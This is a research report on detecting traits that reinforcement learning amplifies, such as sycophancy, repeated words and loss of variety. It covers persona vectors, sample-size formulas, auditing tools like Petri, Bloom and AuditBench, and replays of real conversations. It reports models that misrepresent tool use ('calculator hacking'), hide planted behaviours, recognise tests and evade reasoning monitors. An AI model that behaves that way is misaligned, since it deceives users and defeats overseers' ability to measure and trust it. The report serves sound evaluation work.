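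The forecast at β = 5 is much less certain, because four answers supply more than half of the total weight. If only two flattering answers had scored 2.0 and the other eight 1.0, the forecast would have been 36%. Statisticians check for this problem with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights,

which is 80 at β = 1 and 14 at β = 5. At β = 1,000, a common setting, it is 4 and the forecast is 100%. That figure depends entirely on which type of answer happened to get the highest score in the sample, so it is a poor prediction of what a real run would do. A developer can get a more useful picture by forecasting at several levels of pressure and drawing more samples wherever the effective sample size is small.

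Rare traits need a different approach, since 100 ordinary answers may include no flattery. Answers written under instructions to flatter or correct the user, like those Shapira and colleagues used, make the reward gap easier to estimate, but the starting rate still has to come from ordinary samples.

The sign of such a gap predicted the direction of change under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues didn't test whether the formula predicts the size of the change in a full RLHF run, and there are reasons to doubt it. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, two checkpoints with the same starting accuracy ended with very different accuracies after the same training. A forecast is therefore best used to decide which traits to watch.

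For DPO, the developer can measure how often the trait appears in the preferred and rejected answers instead of scoring new ones, because the ratio between the two rates predicted flattery well in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

### Persona vectors

A developer can also look for a trait in the model's internal activations. A persona vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Lambert explains, it starts from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure turns the description into instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it. The model answers the same questions under both, and the researchers calculate

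persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Projecting an answer's activations onto this vector gives a single number for how far they point towards the trait. To predict the effect of a training set, the researchers compare its answers with those the model would have written anyway:

projection difference = average projection of the training answers − average projection of the model's own answers to the same prompts.

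If the training answers average 5 for a trait and the model's own answers average 2, the difference is +3, and training should strengthen the trait. The subtraction matters because some prompts bring out the trait whatever the training data contain.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on datasets that encouraged malice, sycophancy or made-up facts to different degrees. The models' shifts along the persona vectors correlated with how strongly they showed the traits afterwards, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Those shifts can only be measured after training, but the projection difference, which can be measured beforehand, also predicted how strongly the models would show the traits.

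The experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of training answers to project, so a developer could instead sample answers from the starting model and compare the projections of high-reward and low-reward answers. This would estimate whether the reward favours the trait, using the vector instead of a judge to measure the trait in each answer.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for the idea that post-training amplifies existing traits. It took vectors from early pretraining checkpoints, added them to the finished model's activations and found that they still changed its behaviour as expected. It concludes that post-training "only tunes" how strongly a persona is expressed, with most of the suppression happening during DPO. But a base model can have a vector for flattery without flattering often, so finding the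 vector doesn't replace measuring how often the base model flatters.

The method doesn't work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract some directions, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. A direction can also be too weak to trust, as Yang and colleagues' flattery direction was in Olmo 3. Before using a vector to rank training data, a developer should check that adding it to the activations changes the model's behaviour.

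### Watching a training run

During training, the developer can give every checkpoint the same prompts at the same sampling settings and record how often each trait appears, how varied the answers are and the KL distance from the starting model. Checkpoints need to be frequent enough to show a trait that rises and then falls, as the pursuit of resources and continued operation did in Olmo 3.

The KL distance limits how much any trait can have changed. If a trait's rate has moved from p to q, then

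KL ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For a trait to rise from 10% to 40% of answers, the KL per answer must be at least 0.31, so a model with a KL of 0.1 can't have changed that much. A rise from 0.1% to 5% requires only 0.15, though it makes the trait fifty times as common. A small KL therefore limits how much a common trait can have grown, but a rare trait may still have become many times as common. With a KL of 7, a trait could have gone from 0.1% to 99.9%, but the KL doesn't show which traits changed.

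To search for unexpected traits, a developer can take each word or formatting feature in the training outputs and compare the average rewards of answers to the same task with and without it. The features to examine first are those that both earn more reward and are becoming more common. In the goblin investigation, by contrast, OpenAI already suspected the word and looked for the reward that favoured it.

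Such a search produces many false alarms. With 10,000 words and the usual 5% significance level, about 500 would look suspicious by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of words tested, which lowers it to 5 in a million, controls this but can miss weaker effects. The developer can then retest the leading candidates on fresh outputs. A word search could have flagged "goblin" without anyone noticing it first, but would be much less likely to catch flattery, which can be worded in many ways.

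### How many answers a comparison needs

Whether the comparison is between checkpoints or between finished models, a small sample can easily miss a real change. For two rates p and q, the number of answers needed from each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 10% to 15%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 700.

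| Rise in the trait | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 30 |
| 10% to 15% | 700 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 24,000 |

The formula assumes independent answers. Ten answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 700 answers to 70 prompts contain less information than one answer to each of 700 prompts. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.3, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, to about 2,600. Giving both models the same prompts offsets part of this increase, because differences between prompts then partly cancel out.

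An AI judge's mistakes matter most when the trait is rare. Suppose the judge catches every flattering answer but also flags 1% of the others. If the true rate of flattery rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured rate rises from about 1.1% to 1.2%, and detecting the change takes about 180,000 answers per model instead of 24,000. Improving the judge, or having people check everything it flags, may take less work than collecting the extra answers.

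Testing many traits at once also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent traits and no real changes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% significance threshold. Tightening the threshold to 0.25% for each trait corrects for this, but detecting a rise from 10% to 15% then takes about 1,300 answers instead of about 700.

### Automated audits

Writing test conversations by hand is slow, so AI companies increasingly have other models do it. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher briefly describes a scenario and an auditor model runs it. The auditor plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the conversation on sycophancy, deception and other traits. Anthropic tried the first release's 111 scenarios on 14 models.

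Petri scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often a trait appears in ordinary use. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the average score depends on how many scenarios could bring it out. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute values are largely arbitrary for this reason. It ran 181 scenarios on each model with two auditors and had three judges score every conversation, giving 1,086 scores per model. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 was tested with Petri before release.

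Bloom, a companion tool, measures one named behaviour in depth. One model analyses a description of the behaviour, and another writes scenarios likely to bring it out. A third acts out the scenarios with the model under test, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main metric is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested whether their tool, also called Bloom, could detect known traits. They used system prompts to produce ten unusual behaviours in Claude models, then compared them with the same models without those prompts. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine behaviours. It didn't for self-promotion, because the ordinary model showed it just as often, which illustrates why a high score means little without a measurement of the starting model.

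Results from Bloom also depend on the auditor, the model that runs the conversations. With GPT-5 as the auditor, a model whose system prompt made it increasingly peppy scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about 6 points with other auditors. Developers measuring a trait's growth should therefore use the same auditor, judge and settings before and after training. Even then, the two models face different conversations because the auditor adapts to each reply. Bloom can instead give both models the same single prompts, for a cleaner comparison.

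Sample sizes are also modest. Bloom's published benchmarks used three sets of 100 conversations per model. By the formula above, 300 conversations are enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 18%, but often not a rise to 15%.

Finding a trait that nobody has named is harder than testing for a known one, as Bloom does. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and to deny it. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour about 37% of the time, even with up to ten guesses. With the best tools, it succeeded more than 50% of the time.

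The agent found flattery easily because the flattering models flattered in nearly every response. It often missed traits that appeared only in certain contexts, such as enthusiasm reserved for Anthropic researchers. The most useful tools had another model generate widely varied prompts. In one case, the model under test wrote messages from imagined users, some of whom introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. When the agent sent these messages back, the model showed its hidden enthusiasm.

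Goblins also depended on context, so an audit that used only ChatGPT's default personality could have missed most of them. However, the success rates in *AuditBench* don't carry over directly to traits that reinforcement learning has strengthened. For example, a model that has become wordier hasn't been trained to hide it, which should make the trait easier to find, but the change may also be much smaller than a planted behaviour.

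### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has developed a test based on ordinary use, called deployment simulation. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and keeps everything up to a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for each unwanted behaviour. The share of replies flagged for a behaviour is a direct forecast of how often it will occur after release.

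In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked this method against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 behaviours, including producing banned content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

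OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) pays particular attention to behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 13 such cases, it compares the replays with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 cases and the older tests in 7. Including behaviours that the older tests didn't cover, the replays were right 84% of the time. The paper reports that forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

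Those results are less impressive when compared with a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than that forecast on 11 of 20 behaviours, but no more accurate on average. They were more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change that much.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product. Williams and colleagues calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Replays were better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting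 its rate. When the researchers ran their automated search on replays for GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, it found the problem, so OpenAI could have caught it before release.

Replays should suit the traits in this report well, because flattery, length and favourite words seldom depend on tools. OpenAI could have counted "goblin" in replayed answers without a grader. The 19 behaviours listed in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) include emotional reliance and concealed uncertainty, but not general flattery, wordiness or lack of variety. The method can measure any of those missing traits if someone adds them to the list.

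Replays can also miss traits that build up over a conversation, because the new model writes only one reply. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but some traits take several turns to develop. In Soligo and colleagues' tests, the average frustration score of Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. With ordinary user requests, no model showed strong frustration until the third turn. A replay would include the earlier turns, but the previous model, which may have been calmer, would have written them.

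Researchers outside OpenAI can use WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of them, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% at least once. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Tests with WildChat correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, which is too unreliable to settle whether a trait grew between two releases. They were much less accurate for behaviours linked to long tasks with tools, which are rare in the older conversations.

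### Variety and slow growth

None of these tests will detect a loss of variety if the judge reads one answer at a time. If an assistant names every lighthouse keeper Elias, each story can still look fine on its own. The developer has to sample several answers to each prompt and compare them, using measures such as embedding distance or the number of clusters the answers form.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of this kind. A model answers each open-ended request ten times, and its score depends on how many answers differ in ways that would matter to a user, not just in wording. The leading models produced much less variety than human writers did, and larger models often produced less than smaller ones from the same family. To measure how much more alike a model's answers became during training, a developer would need to test the base and SFT models too,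 since most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 came before reinforcement learning.

The natural comparison for a new model is its predecessor, because users will notice the difference, but this comparison can hide slow growth in any trait. Suppose each release makes a trait 1.3 times as common, and the company investigates only increases of 1.5 times or more. After five releases, the trait is 3.7 times as common, but no increase has been large enough to investigate. Comparing every release with the same old model would reveal the trend. It would also help when a trait has already grown in the predecessor, as mentions of goblins had by the time OpenAI tested GPT-5.5.

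### Judges and users who like the trait

A judge that shares the model's bias can score a growing trait as an improvement. AI judges favoured sycophantic answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, so a test in which they choose the model with better answers could reward flattery. A narrower question, such as whether the answer endorses a false statement, depends less on the judge's taste.

Developers also need to check the judge's scores against human scores. Gupta and colleagues did this for 11 possible judges on 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models.

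Agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence, because both may have the same bias. Soligo and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rescore 260 responses that Claude had judged for frustration, and 78% of the new scores were within one point of Claude's. Sheahan and Carroll worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models when ranking 15 models from four companies. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but the replacement could easily have the same preference. The judges in *Petri 2.0* came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which better guards against a judge favouring its own company's models.

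User ratings have the same weakness if users like the trait, as they seemed to in OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o. Developers can still use ratings to check whether users prefer flattery, by comparing the scores of flattering and correcting answers to similar requests. If flattering answers consistently score higher, the ratings are unsafe to use as a reward or as the deciding test for release, at least until the developer corrects for the difference.

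### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and OpenAI reports that this has already affected alignment test results. This awareness can grow during reinforcement learning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one large training run in which signs of test awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. If measured flattery fell over the same run, part of the fall could come from the model recognising tests more often.

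The problem affects current commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Apollo Research, quoted by the AI news site Transformer, had concluded that because the earlier GPT-6 Astra was aware of tests, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

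Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests. When it wasn't asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 27% of tests for scheming, but in fewer than 0.02% of real conversations and replays.

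Auditors can also make invented scenarios more realistic. *Petri 2.0* added more natural scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. These changes together typically cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by 47%. They also made several models less likely to take drastic action on their own, apparently because the opportunities to misbehave were harder to notice. A lower score after such a change can therefore come from the new scenarios rather than the model, so the developer needs to run the old and new models on the same version of the test.

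Test awareness probably distorts measurements of some traits more than others. A model that realises it is being tested has an obvious reason to avoid lying or flattering, but less reason to avoid a favourite word that nobody seems to dislike. Developers can check for distortion by measuring the same trait in a traditional test and in replays of similar requests. If flattery is much rarer in the test, the test is a poor guide to what users will see.
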